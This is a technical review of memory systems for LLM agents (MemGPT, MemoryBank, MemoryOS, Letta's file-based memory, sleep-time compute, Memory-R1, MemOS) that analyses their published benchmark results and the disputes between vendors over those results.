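LongMemEval's 30 preference questions are closer to ordinary chat. They test whether the assistant uses information about the user to personalize its response, and the judge grades that response against a description of what a good one would include. Du and colleagues report separate scores for these questions, shown here as the number correct out of 30. Self-RAG is a method in which the model decides at each step whether to search again or answer.

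| Model | One search | Self-RAG | MemR3 | Whole history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 17 | 8 | 18 | 12 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 22 | 24 | 26 | 17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 26 | 19 | 26 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15 | 6 | 26 | 14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21 | 17 | 25 | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16 | 5 | 24 | 12 |

MemR3 matched or beat a single search with every model, by up to 11 questions. Self-RAG did worse than a single search with five of the six models. It also did worse on most other kinds of question, so the problem may be how it accumulates text rather than a failure to recognize that a preference matters.

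The most surprising result is in the last column, where every model did worse with the whole history in its prompt than with a single search. A model can give a generic answer even when the user's preference is in its prompt. Retrieval may help here partly by making the preference harder to overlook.

These questions are easier than the dinner example. With every model, one search found enough information for at least half of them, so the request and the preference must often share a subject. In the InMind test, which left out tasks where they overlap in this way, every method that had to retrieve the fact did far worse.

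## Do memory tiers improve recall? MemoryBank and MemGPT re-tested

Unlike MemoryBank, MemGPT writes its own queries and divides its memory into tiers. Deep Memory Retrieval could not show whether the tiers help. The main direct comparison of the two systems is in *Memory in the LLM Era*, for which Wu, Lin and colleagues rebuilt twelve memory systems in one framework. All twelve used the same language models and embedding model, and each search returned ten results. RecurrentGPT was not included, and there seems to be no published test of it on dialogue.

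In the revised version of the paper, MemoryBank scored higher than MemGPT on both LoCoMo and LongMemEval. In an earlier version, which covered ten systems and used older models, MemGPT was mostly ahead.

| Version | Test and measure | Model | MemoryBank | MemGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised | LoCoMo, judged accuracy | Qwen3.5-9B | 67.21 | 49.68 |
| Revised | LoCoMo, judged accuracy | 27B model | 71.17 | 63.90 |
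| Revised | LongMemEval, F1 | Qwen3.5-9B | 33.04 | 30.36 |
| Revised | LongMemEval, F1 | 27B model | 38.66 | 34.80 |
| Earlier | LoCoMo, F1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 14.84 | 19.42 |
| Earlier | LoCoMo, F1 | Qwen2.5-72B | 21.61 | 25.40 |
| Earlier | LongMemEval, F1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 27.65 | 29.16 |
| Earlier | LongMemEval, F1 | Qwen2.5-72B | 35.79 | 32.63 |

The biggest reversal is on LoCoMo, where these scores differ in both the model and the measure used. The judge's prompt is the lenient kind described in the first section, so MemoryBank's 67.21% may overstate its accuracy. But leniency would explain its 17.5-point lead over MemGPT only if MemoryBank gave vague answers more often.

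A change in how the framework rebuilt either system could also have reversed the ranking. For example, MemoryBank's forgetting rule could have deleted much of a LoCoMo conversation if it was running in the earlier tests. The revised results deserve more weight because they use newer models, but the ranking is not firmly established, since it reversed between versions of the same study.

### Results by question type

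The earlier version's F1 scores show where each system did better:

| Question type | MemoryBank, 7B | MemGPT, 7B | MemoryBank, 72B | MemGPT, 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongMemEval: facts from the user | 46.28 | 52.82 | 52.96 | 54.81 |
| LongMemEval: details from the assistant | 49.31 | 52.26 | 57.41 | 63.23 |
| LongMemEval: preferences | 13.96 | 13.61 | 12.53 | 4.78 |
| LongMemEval: several sessions | 19.41 | 18.61 | 28.21 | 19.29 |
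| LongMemEval: time | 17.80 | 21.65 | 25.32 | 24.48 |
| LongMemEval: changed facts | 31.51 | 28.09 | 36.02 | 29.21 |
| LoCoMo: single-hop | 15.34 | 21.31 | 24.54 | 28.78 |
| LoCoMo: multi-hop | 16.63 | 18.92 | 23.28 | 24.21 |
| LoCoMo: time | 11.57 | 17.37 | 13.21 | 20.28 |
| LoCoMo: open-domain | 16.09 | 11.14 | 19.12 | 16.42 |

MemGPT recalled single facts better on both tests and with both models. MemoryBank was better on facts that had changed, by 3.4 points with the smaller model and 6.8 with the larger. The designs suggest the opposite, since MemGPT's model can correct an outdated entry in its working context, while MemoryBank only adds new text. Either the Qwen models seldom made such corrections or the corrected entries did not reach the answering prompt.

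Both systems did poorly on questions that combine several sessions. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the lack of links between related memories, and note that Mem0, which updates similar memories together, scored 18.6% higher than MemoryBank on these questions with the 7B model. But MemoryBank's score rose from 19.41 to 28.21 with the larger model, even though its memories were still not linked, so a better model can apparently combine some of them when it answers.

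The paper recommends MemoryBank for chatbots that need a profile of their user. The preference scores here do little to support this recommendation, because word overlap is a poor way to score answers to LongMemEval's 30 open-ended preference questions.

### What the rebuilt MemGPT could show

The paper lists MemGPT as making no model calls at query time. Its appendix on the choice of systems mentions keyword, embedding, structural and hybrid retrieval among the designs covered, but not retrieval guided by a language model. The rebuilt MemGPT therefore probably searched only once, using the unchanged question as the query.

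If so, the comparison leaves out the step-by-step searching that found Ana's diet in the dinner example. The scores would show how well MemGPT's model fills its memory and how well a single search retrieves from it, but not whether a model recalls more when it writes its own queries and reads the results before searching again.

The size of the prompt raises another doubt about the LoCoMo scores. The earlier version allowed a prompt of 20,000 tokens, longer than the average LoCoMo conversation. Under Packer and colleagues' published rules, MemGPT would have kept most conversations in its message queue and rarely flushed anything. Its F1 of 19.42 may depend more on how Qwen2.5-7B handled a long prompt, or on how the framework rebuilt the queue, than on the memory tiers.

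When the search is reduced to one step, a flat store could plausibly outperform a tiered one. MemoryBank's search ranks all the stored turns together. If MemGPT's search covers only the working context and archival storage, it cannot retrieve anything the model did not save there. If it also covers recall storage, the three stores may have to share ten places in the results, and weak matches from one could displace better matches from another.

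The revised LoCoMo scores also suggest that MemGPT depends more on the model's skill than MemoryBank does. Moving from the 9B to the 27B model raised MemGPT's accuracy by 14.2 points and MemoryBank's by 4.0. This is consistent with the warning in MemGPT's README that performance with open models depends heavily on how well they call functions.

The larger model helped MemGPT more than MemoryBank only on LoCoMo in the revised version. On LongMemEval in that version, it added 5.6 points to MemoryBank's F1 and 4.4 to MemGPT's. In the earlier version, it helped MemoryBank more on both tests. MemGPT may have gained so much on LoCoMo partly because it started from a low score. It is still plausible that MemGPT depends on the model's ability, since GPT-3.5 had trouble with function calls in 2023, but only one of these four comparisons supports this.

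### Hierarchies, tiers and MemoryOS

One of the paper's main lessons is that hierarchical organization works better than a flat structure. MemGPT's low scores don't contradict this, because Wu and colleagues use "hierarchical" in a different sense. Their hierarchies include trees, in which general summaries branch into more detailed ones and finally into the original messages. A tree can be a single store with no tiers. In an appendix, they classify MemGPT itself as flat, following a survey that sorts memories by the links between entries.

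The same appendix pairs flat and hierarchical systems that represent memories the same way. Comparing the F1 scores from the earlier version within each pair gives a rough test of what the extra levels add. The flat system's score comes first in each pair.

| Form of memory | Flat system | Hierarchical system | LoCoMo, 7B | LoCoMo, 72B | LongMemEval, 7B | LongMemEval, 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
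| Separate entries | MemoryBank | MemoryOS | 14.84, 28.34 | 21.61, 39.63 | 27.65, 32.50 | 35.79, 46.04 |
| Graph | Mem0, graph version | Zep | 27.71, 33.82 | 32.07, 37.45 | Zep unfinished | Zep unfinished |
| Tree | MemTree | MemOS | 29.68, 37.05 | 34.85, 42.79 | 36.92, 32.48 | 44.25, 39.88 |

The hierarchical system won every pair on LoCoMo, but MemTree beat MemOS on LongMemEval with both models. Zep did not finish writing its LongMemEval memories within the two-day limit. The paired systems differ in many other ways, so the scores do not isolate the effect of levels.

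MemoryOS gives the strongest evidence for tiers in these results. It has short-term, mid-term and long-term memory. In the earlier version, it scored 3 to 14 points higher than MemGPT on both tests with both models, and with the 72B model it had the highest LongMemEval score. Fixed rules move text between its tiers, whereas MemGPT's model selects what to save and where.

Wu and colleagues built a new system on MemoryOS's tiers, and its published algorithm shows how such rules can work:

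- New messages enter a short-term queue. When the queue is full, the program removes the oldest half and divides it into segments on related subjects.
- Each segment joins a mid-term tree with a summary of its messages, and summaries higher up the tree cover several segments. The original messages stay at the bottom.
- The program gives each segment a heat score, based on how often and how recently it has been used. Segments above a threshold also go into long-term memory.
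- For each question, the program includes the whole short-term queue and searches both other tiers.

MemoryBank uses a model to write summaries, but unlike MemGPT, it does not rely on the model to identify important facts or to detect when a question needs memory.

Like MemoryBank's forgetting rule, the heat score favors subjects that come up often, so a fact the user mentioned once might never reach long-term memory. This does less harm than in MemoryBank because the segment containing the fact stays in the mid-term tree, where a search can still find it.

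Wu and colleagues argue that rules spare the model a difficult job. The comparison between MemoryOS and MemGPT fits that view, but MemOS is a counterexample. Like MemGPT, it has the model manage memory through function calls, and it beat MemoryOS on LoCoMo with both Qwen2.5 models, although it used many more tokens. MemoryOS also links related segments, which MemGPT does not, so its lead over MemGPT may not come from the promotion rules.

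### Removing the parts one at a time

Tests that remove parts of the new system give better evidence about the tiers, because most of the design stays the same. These are F1 scores on LoCoMo in the revised version:

| System | F1 |
|---|---|
| Full system | 43.40 |
| Without segments | 41.15 |
| Graph in place of the tree | 40.60 |
| Without the tree | 39.01 |
| Tree only (MemTree) | 38.53 |
| Tiers only (MemoryOS) | 37.36 |

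The tree contributed more than the segments. The tiers' contribution is harder to isolate because the program forms segments only when it moves text from one tier to the next, so removing the tiers also removes the segments. MemTree, which has only the tree, scores 4.87 points lower than the full system. The segments account for 2.25 of those points, which leaves about 2.6 for the tiers. This estimate is rough because MemTree is a separate system, not the full system with its tiers and segments removed.

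Other changes can easily produce a difference of that size. Zep and MemoryOS had nearly equal F1 scores (35.93 and 35.72) until their answers were shortened before scoring, which raised Zep's score by 6.96 points and MemoryOS's by 1.64, leaving them 5.5 points apart. The small gain from tiers may be real, but the study does not show that the tiers matter as much as the form of the stored text.

### Longer histories and older evidence

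Wu and colleagues tested whether tiers might be more useful as a conversation grows by cutting each LongMemEval history to half its length or extending it to 150% and 200%. Scores fell steadily for nearly every system as the histories grew. They report that the decline was worse for MemGPT and MemOS, and attribute this to failed function calls and index conflicts as the model had more memories to manage. MemoryOS, which uses fixed rules, was more stable.

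The method makes it difficult to separate the effect of a longer history from the effect of older evidence, because the extra sessions always went at the end. A system that favors recent information would lose accuracy for both reasons.

In another test, the researchers kept the length constant and moved the session containing the evidence into the first, middle or last third. MemTree's overall F1 rose from 34.13 with the evidence in the first third to 37.37 with it in the last, and MemOS's rose from 29.10 to 34.40. MemoryOS gained only 1.29 points. Wu and colleagues suggest that MemTree and MemOS keep rewriting their higher-level summaries, which gives recent sessions more influence, while MemoryOS mostly leaves older segments unchanged.

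The age of the evidence mattered most for facts mentioned in passing. On questions about what the user had said, MemTree scored 52.85 when the evidence came early and 63.59 when it came late. Scores on preference questions changed by about one point or less, which the paper attributes to preferences persisting. But those scores were only around 10, so they had little room to fall.

These results support keeping older memories separate from newer ones. Tiers can do this, but so can a plain log, since nothing rewrites its old entries. MemoryOS's stability is therefore a reason to prefer its tiers to a summary tree that keeps changing, but not a reason to prefer them to searching the original turns.

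### MemoryArena: using memory in a task

An agent may also need its memory to finish a job. In MemoryArena, a third test in Wu and colleagues' study, tasks average about seven dependent steps and some 57 actions. Some involve buying several products that work together, or planning a trip for a group whose members join one by one. Others are web searches with conditions added along the way, and long mathematics and physics problems whose later steps use earlier results.

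Eleven systems took the test with Qwen3.5-9B. The table gives the percentage of tasks that four of them completed:

| System | Shopping | Travel | Web search | Mathematics | Physics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zep | 0 | 0 | 2.26 | 15.00 | 45.00 | 12.45 |
| MemoryBank | 0 | 0 | 5.43 | 17.50 | 35.00 | 11.59 |
| MemGPT | 0 | 0 | 3.62 | 20.00 | 20.00 | 8.72 |
| MemoryOS | 0 | 0 | 2.26 | 15.00 | 15.00 | 6.45 |

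MemoryBank's average is 2.9 points higher than MemGPT's, but the gap depends on very few tasks. All the physics scores are multiples of 5%, which suggests the test had 20 problems. If so, MemoryBank solved seven and MemGPT four, and the three extra problems account for the whole gap.

Neither MemGPT nor MemoryBank made clearly more partial progress. MemGPT completed a larger share of the steps in shopping (36.45% to 32.08%) and mathematics (28.58% to 24.49%), while MemoryBank did better in physics (54.04% to 49.04%). No system completed any shopping or travel tasks. With a model this small, many failures may have been unrelated to memory. MemoryOS was near the bottom here after doing well on questions about conversations, which is evidence against treating it as generally superior.

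### MemoryAgentBench: searching without the model's own notes

Hu, Wang and McAuley (2026) tested MemGPT on four abilities in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*. Using their benchmark, MemoryAgentBench, they gave each system long texts in pieces and then asked questions about them. They also tested plain search over the same texts, but not MemoryBank or RecurrentGPT.

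Accurate retrieval means finding facts in documents, novels and chat histories. Test-time learning means learning a task from examples, such as sorting bank customers' messages by subject. For long-range understanding, the system summarizes novels and solves detective stories. For selective forgetting, it reads numbered facts that contradict one another and must answer from the newest.

These are the average scores with GPT-4o mini. The last column shows the scores when the prompt includes as much of the recent text as fits in the model's 128,000-token window.

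| Ability | MemGPT | Embedding search | Keyword search (BM25) | Text in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate retrieval | 34.3 | 53.8 | 60.5 | 49.2 |
| Test-time learning | 40.8 | 42.7 | 44.5 | 48.6 |
| Long-range understanding | 22.4 | 36.3 | 35.6 | 46.2 |
| Selective forgetting | 15.5 | 15.5 | 25.5 | 25.0 |
| Overall | 28.3 | 37.1 | 41.5 | 42.2 |

MemGPT did not beat plain search on any of the four parts. The part closest to ordinary chat uses LongMemEval questions, with the histories joined into five conversations of about 355,000 tokens each. MemGPT answered 32.0% of the 300 questions correctly, compared with 48.3% for embedding search and 45.3% for keyword search. The gap between MemGPT and embedding search is about 49 answers, which is too large to put down to chance.

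Like Wu and colleagues, Hu and colleagues tested only part of MemGPT. They inserted the texts directly into archival storage, so the model did not choose what to save, and then sent each question to the agent as a message. MemGPT took 9 to 12 seconds per question on two of the tests, while a plain embedding search took less than 2, which suggests that the agent was making several model calls.

Neither study therefore shows how the complete MemGPT design performs. In Wu and colleagues' study, MemGPT apparently wrote its own memories but not its own queries. In MemoryAgentBench, the agent controlled the search but had no notes of its own about the texts. The working context, which was the useful tier in Packer and colleagues' test of conversation openers, had little chance to help.

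MemoryAgentBench still gives fairly direct evidence against letting GPT-4o mini run the search. The documents were in the store, and a single search by either plain method produced more correct answers. The agent may have searched too little or written poor queries. It was also more sensitive to the size of the stored pieces. On questions that one document could answer, its accuracy fell from 41% with 512-token pieces to 27% with 4,096-token pieces, while keyword search scored 66% with both.

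MemGPT scored 2.5 on summaries of novels, against 28.9 for the model with the text in its prompt. This low score for long-range understanding is less informative about recall, because a summary has to cover the whole plot and a few searches return only fragments. Plain search also did badly on this task, with scores below 20.

On selective forgetting, MemGPT and embedding search both scored 28% when one fact was enough and 3% when the answer required several. MemGPT's ability to edit its memory made no difference, probably because the contradictory facts were all in archival storage and nobody had asked the agent to clean them up before the questions began. The best system in the study, GPT-5-mini with the text in its prompt, scored only 28% on the questions that needed several facts.

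GPT-4o mini is far behind current models, and other results in the study suggest that this matters for agents that manage their own memory. MIRIX has six kinds of memory, each with its own agent. On four of the tasks, replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 mini raised its average score from 15.9 to 25.6, while keyword search went from 38.8 to 40.2. With the better model, MIRIX also answered 75% of the questions that required several documents, the highest score of any system on that task. MIRIX took about six hours to write its memory for that test, while building the keyword index took a fraction of a second. Hu and colleagues did not repeat the MemGPT tests with a stronger model.

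## What became of MemGPT's design: Letta, memory files and trained memory managers

MemGPT grew out of an effort at the University of California, Berkeley, to improve the memory of Discord chatbots. In September 2024 its developers announced a company, Letta, and gave their software the same name. They now use "MemGPT" only for the design in the paper. Letta's later changes are evidence of which parts of that design the developers thought worth keeping.

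### The end of the heartbeat

MemGPT's model replied by calling `send_message`, and it stopped after each call unless it had set `request_heartbeat=true`. According to Letta's *Heartbeats (legacy)*, the program also ran the model again automatically if a call failed, so that the model could correct the mistake.

Letta announced in October 2025 that it was dropping the heartbeat and the `send_message` function. (Its documentation, *Agent architecture naming history*, dates the new version to early 2025.) In 2023, models had no built-in reasoning, so MemGPT added fields to each function call where the model could reason and signal whether to continue. Newer models learn during training to reason, call several functions in a row and decide when to stop. Letta argues that agents work better when the program follows the patterns the model learned in training. In the new version, the model uses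 its built-in reasoning and writes its replies as plain text.

The announcement states that this "significantly improves performance" with models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but gives no scores. It also lists drawbacks. Developers often see only a summary of a model's built-in reasoning, and they cannot edit it or pass it to another company's model. An agent that runs on a timer also needs special instructions, because the standard ones no longer include heartbeats.

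### From memory functions to files

In February 2026, Letta began storing an agent's memory as text files in a Git repository, a version-controlled folder of the kind programmers use for code. The agent reads and edits these files with ordinary file commands. In March, Letta announced that it would remove the older memory functions, such as `core_memory_replace`, because they dated from a time when agents could not run programs on a computer.

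Letta's *MemFS*, the documentation for the new system, shows that much of the original layout survives:

| MemGPT in 2023 | Letta in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Working context, always in the prompt | Files in the top folder, always in the prompt |
| Archival storage, searched by function call | Files in indexed subfolders, opened when needed |
| Recall storage, a searchable log of messages | A searchable log of messages, separate from the files |
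| Special functions for editing memory | Ordinary file commands |
| `request_heartbeat` and `send_message` | Dropped |

The biggest change in searching is that the files have no embedding index unless a developer adds one. The agent finds a note by its file name or by matching text. Letta's cloud service can still search old messages by keyword, embedding or both, while the local version only matches text. According to another Letta page, agents on a Docker server (a common way to self-host the software) are an exception and keep the older memory blocks.

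File names could help with MemGPT's most persistent problem, which is that nothing in the prompt shows that a search is needed. The names of the agent's folders stay visible after their contents have left the prompt. In the dinner example, a folder called `diets-and-allergies` would give the model a reason to look inside before suggesting a meal. The one-line notes that Mason's Pichay leaves when it removes a file work in much the same way. But this helps only with facts that the model has filed under a sensible name, so a peanut allergy that appears only in the message log is as hard to find as before.

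Git also keeps every earlier version of a file. When a model replaces "I watch horror movies" with "I like romantic comedies", the old line remains in the file's history, although the agent would have to look there to find it. When files become disorganized, a second agent can run Letta's "defragmentation" procedure, which splits long files, merges duplicates and aims for 15 to 25 files in total.

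Such tidying probably doesn't improve answers. *Filesystem-Based Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) compared agent-organized folders with an unorganized copy of the same material and with search over short pieces of it. Organizing roughly halved the cost of retrieval for large amounts of material, but it didn't improve any agent's answers. As the memory grew, the folders became disorganized with all but the strongest model. The choice of file tools affected the result as much as the choice of model. The tests of written memory gave similar results.

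Anthropic also stores agent memory in files. *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a memory for agents that developers build with Claude, a separate product from the Claude chat app. Claude works on the files with the same command-line and programming tools it uses for other tasks, so the model itself chooses what to look for. Developers can export the files, manage them through a programming interface and control what the agent keeps. Anthropic's reason for using files is similar to Letta's. It found that agents use memory best when the memory relies on tools they already know.

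### A score of 74% and a dispute over LoCoMo

Letta had tested a simpler file system before it introduced MemFS. In *Benchmarking AI Agent Memory* (2025), Letta put the LoCoMo conversations into files and had GPT-4o mini answer the questions by searching them. The agent scored 74.0%. Mem0, a rival company, had reported 68.5% for the best version of its own memory system. Letta concluded that an agent's skill with its tools matters more than the type of memory store, and that models are good with files because their training included working with files.

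The test doesn't establish either point. Letta ran it on its own product, and the files were less plain than the post's subtitle, "Is a Filesystem All You Need?", suggests. The software automatically created embeddings of their contents, and the agent had to begin with an embedding search. It could then search again, by meaning or by exact text, until it chose to answer. This was in effect raw-history retrieval with queries written by the model. In one example, the model shortened a question about how Calvin stays motivated to "Calvin motivation setbacks".

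Letta also doesn't report a score for a single search with the original question. In the MemR3 experiments, that method scored 75.54% on LoCoMo with the same model. The small gap between that score and Letta's 74.0% means little because the two studies used different procedures, but 74.0% is an ordinary result for searching the original turns. In Mem0's own tests, putting the whole conversation in the prompt scored about 73%.

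Letta ran its test partly because Mem0 had published a LoCoMo score for MemGPT. Letta's developers, who include MemGPT's creators, could not work out how Mem0 had loaded the conversations into MemGPT without rewriting much of its code. They say Mem0 did not respond when they asked.

Mem0 has had a longer argument with Zep, whose developers set out their side in Zep's *Lies, Damn Lies, & Statistics*. They object that Mem0 tested Zep incorrectly, by labelling both speakers as the user and by adding dates to the text of messages instead of using Zep's date field. Mem0 had a complaint of its own. According to Atlan, a data software company, it accused Zep of mishandling LoCoMo's adversarial questions when calculating its score. Zep later admitted a calculation error and published a lower figure. A comparison page by Mem0 from April 2026 quotes a more recent Zep result. Together, these sources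 give five scores for Zep on one test:

| Origin of the score | Zep's score on LoCoMo |
|---|---|
| Zep's first claim | 84% |
| Mem0's recalculation of that claim | 58.44% |
| Mem0's own test of Zep | 65.99% |
| Zep's corrected score | 75.14% |
| Zep's later result | 80.32% |

The highest and lowest scores differ by more than 25 points. Changes to the software may explain the last row, but the first two rows concern the same claim. Mem0 now reports 91.6% for its own system and acknowledges that the two companies still disagree about method. The scores these companies publish for themselves or each other are a poor basis for choosing between them.

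### Sleep-time compute

*Sleep-time Compute* (Lin, Snell and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for an agent to prepare for the next conversation while it is idle, which is most of the day. Packer and Wooders, two of MemGPT's creators, co-wrote the paper.

Normally a model receives a context c, such as a conversation history, together with a question q. It then spends up to B tokens working out the answer a:

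T_B(q, c) → a

With sleep-time compute, the model first rewrites the context without knowing the question. It later answers from the new version, c′, with a much smaller budget, b:

S(c) → c′, then T_b(q, c′) → a

For the first step, Lin and colleagues instruct the model to call a function named `rethink_memory` repeatedly. Each call rewrites a block of notes to add conclusions that might be useful later. In the dinner example, a model working overnight after day 20 might combine three facts into one note saying that Ana is coming on Saturday and the meal should contain no meat or peanuts. The model could then answer the user's question two days later without a search. However, it could write this note only if it had all three facts in its context that night.

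In the experiments, Lin and colleagues split each mathematics problem into a context and a question, and let the model work on the context first. One context describes a game in which Alice and Bob take turns removing one or four tokens from a stack, and whoever takes the last token wins. The question asks for how many stacks of up to 2,024 tokens Bob can force a win. A model can find the pattern of winning stacks from the context alone.

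The tests used 7,500 school-level problems and 60 from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. On both sets, models that prepared before the question arrived could match the accuracy of models that did not, while using about a fifth as many tokens after it arrived. Preparing more thoroughly raised accuracy further, by up to 13% on the school problems and 18% on the competition problems.

The advantage depended on a tight limit on answer length. When GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini could write long answers to the school problems, they did slightly better without the notes, perhaps because notes written for every possible question contain distractions. OpenAI's o1 gained little on the competition problems. Five sets of notes generally worked better than ten.

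Preparing also uses tokens, so it saves money only if the same preparation helps answer several questions. Lin and colleagues count a token written while the user waits as ten times as expensive as one written beforehand, because fast responses cost more to provide. With that weighting, the average cost per question fell by a factor of up to 2.5 when ten questions were about the same context.

Whether preparation saves money depends heavily on the price ratio. If preparing takes 10,000 tokens and shortens each answer from 500 tokens to 100, then with the tenfold weighting on answer tokens, one question costs 11,000 units with preparation and 5,000 without, while ten questions cost 20,000 with preparation and 50,000 without. If all tokens cost the same, ten questions would take 11,000 tokens with preparation and 5,000 without.

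The benefit was also larger when the question was easier to predict. Lin and colleagues measured predictability by using the language model Llama 2 70B to calculate how probable each question was given its context. Questions in chat are probably harder to predict, because a user can ask about anything, whereas a word problem about a box of toys is likely to be followed by a question about the number of toys.

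In another test, an agent explored a code repository in advance and then had to identify which files to change for a new feature. It needed up to a third fewer tokens than an unprepared agent at low budgets, but did worse at high budgets. None of the experiments tested whether sleep-time compute helps an agent recall a conversation.

The instructions for rewriting memory call for hypotheses as well as logical conclusions. When the model is uncertain, it should state "the most likely new facts that would replace the old facts". This may be harmless in a mathematics problem, where the model can check its work, but in chat the model could store a guess about a user as a fact.

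Letta's current software has some protection against this. A background agent reviews recent conversations and edits a separate copy of the memory files, then merges its changes into the main copy. Git records each change, so a developer who notices a wrong inference can undo it. The original messages also remain in the log.

### Memory-R1: training a model to manage a store

MemGPT and Letta rely on general-purpose models to manage memory. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such models have not been trained to do this well. *Memory-R1* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides that training through reinforcement learning. Its system keeps separate entries in a searchable store, whereas MemAgent carries one short memory from step to step.

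Memory-R1 uses two trained models. During a conversation, a language model extracts information worth keeping, and the program retrieves related entries from the memory store. The first trained model, the Memory Manager, then chooses whether to add an entry, update or delete an old one, or do nothing. When a question arrives, the program retrieves 60 entries. The second model, the Answer Agent, picks out the relevant ones and answers from them.

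Yan and colleagues give an example of the mistakes they want to prevent. A user named Andrew says he has adopted a dog named Buddy, and later says he has adopted another named Scout. An untrained model treats the second statement as a contradiction, deletes Buddy and adds Scout. The trained model updates the entry to say that Andrew has two dogs.

The Memory Manager is trained on whether its changes lead to correct answers, without labels for the correct operation at each turn. After it makes a change, the Answer Agent, which stays fixed at this stage, answers a question from the altered store. The reward is 1 if the answer exactly matches the reference and 0 otherwise. GRPO, the more successful of two training methods, takes a group of attempts and subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, as in MemAgent's training. It also divides each result by the group's standard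 deviation, so if one attempt in four leads to a correct answer, that attempt scores +1.73 and the others score −0.58 each. The other method, PPO, estimates each attempt's advantage from its reward without comparing it with a group.

The training set was small, with only 152 LoCoMo questions. Another 81 served for validation and 1,307 for testing. These are the judged accuracies on the test questions:

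| System | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Search over pieces of the conversation | 13.62 | 12.17 |
| Zep | 42.80 | 38.99 |
| A-Mem | 44.76 | 40.78 |
| Mem0 | 45.68 | 53.30 |
| Imitation of GPT-5 | 58.76 | 61.13 |
| Memory-R1 with PPO | 57.54 | 59.53 |
| Memory-R1 with GRPO | 62.74 | 61.51 |

Training clearly helped, but reinforcement learning may not have been essential. The imitation version has the same design and training questions, but learned by copying GPT-5's examples. It achieved most of the gain over Mem0 with both models. GRPO beat it by 0.38 points, or five questions, with Qwen. PPO did worse than imitation with both models. The stronger argument for reinforcement learning is that it needs only questions with answers, not a better model to copy.

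The comparison with plain search is hard to believe. Searching the conversation directly scored below 14% here, but 55% or more on LoCoMo in most other studies. The small models account for some of that gap, but probably not all of it. The results therefore don't show that a trained memory manager beats a good search of the original turns.

The scores by question type also seem to be mislabeled. The percentages under "open domain" fit a group of 727 questions, which is much closer to LoCoMo's number of single-hop questions than to its 96 open-domain questions. This doesn't affect the overall scores.

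Another limitation is that the reward depends on the training questions. If the Memory Manager deletes a record of a peanut allergy and no question asks about it, the deletion doesn't lower the reward. Yan and colleagues report that the system also did well on LongMemEval and Multi-Session Chat without further training, so it learned something more general than the content of one set of conversations. But those tests also consist of direct questions about the past.

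It is also unclear whether a memory manager should update or delete memories at all. Memory-R1 took its four operations from Mem0, but Mem0's April 2026 version only adds facts and never overwrites or deletes them. Bao and colleagues had found that the same restriction made an earlier version slightly more accurate. In the dog example, a competent model could still count two dogs if the store kept both statements.

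*Librarian Agents* (2026) trains models to manage files, with stricter limits on deletion. The model can create summary files, merge them into higher-level ones and delete those that prove useless, but it can never delete an original document. Each summary links to its sources, so a later search can go back to them.

### MemOS: scheduling, permissions and versions

MemGPT borrowed only paging from operating systems, which also schedule programs, control who may read a file and record changes. *MEMOS* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) applies these other ideas to language models. Its system, MemOS, stores each memory in a unit called a MemCube, along with information such as the memory's source and version.

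MemOS covers three forms of memory. Plaintext memory is stored text, as in the other systems. Activation memory is the internal state a model builds up while reading a prompt, which a program can save to avoid processing the same text twice. Parameter memory is knowledge in the model's weights. A scheduler manages all three and can move information between them. For example, it might turn rules a user has repeated in several conversations into activation memory, or train long-established knowledge into the weights.

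Permissions determine which users and agents may use a memory. A developer could limit a user's preferences to one agent and have them expire when its task ends. The system also logs access, so an administrator can check how an agent used a memory. Version records show how a memory changed. Li and colleagues complain that, as of 2025, users could not follow changes to the memories of ChatGPT and Claude or move those memories to other programs.

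The main evidence for MemOS is a LoCoMo test its developers ran, in which it ranked first in all four question categories, ahead of Mem0, LangMem, Zep and OpenAI's memory. Its results in the neutral re-tests were mixed. All these scores measure whether the system found the right information. They include any effect the scheduler had on the answers but don't isolate it.

LoCoMo cannot test permissions, because each question concerns one conversation that the system may read in full. It also tests versioning poorly because, as Zep's developers point out, none of its questions are designed around facts that change. A proper test would check whether one user's agent can obtain another user's memories, or whether deleting a fact also removes the summaries that mention it.

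This gap is common in research on agent memory. Ding and colleagues reviewed 435 works and found that they focus more on storing and retrieving information than on controlling or correcting it. They describe rollback, which restores an earlier state after a mistake, as the rarest capability. Their proposed test, AOEP-v0, scores both whether a system answers correctly and whether it changes and recovers its records properly. In a pilot, they found that current memory software does not expose some of the information needed to check how records are changed and recovered.
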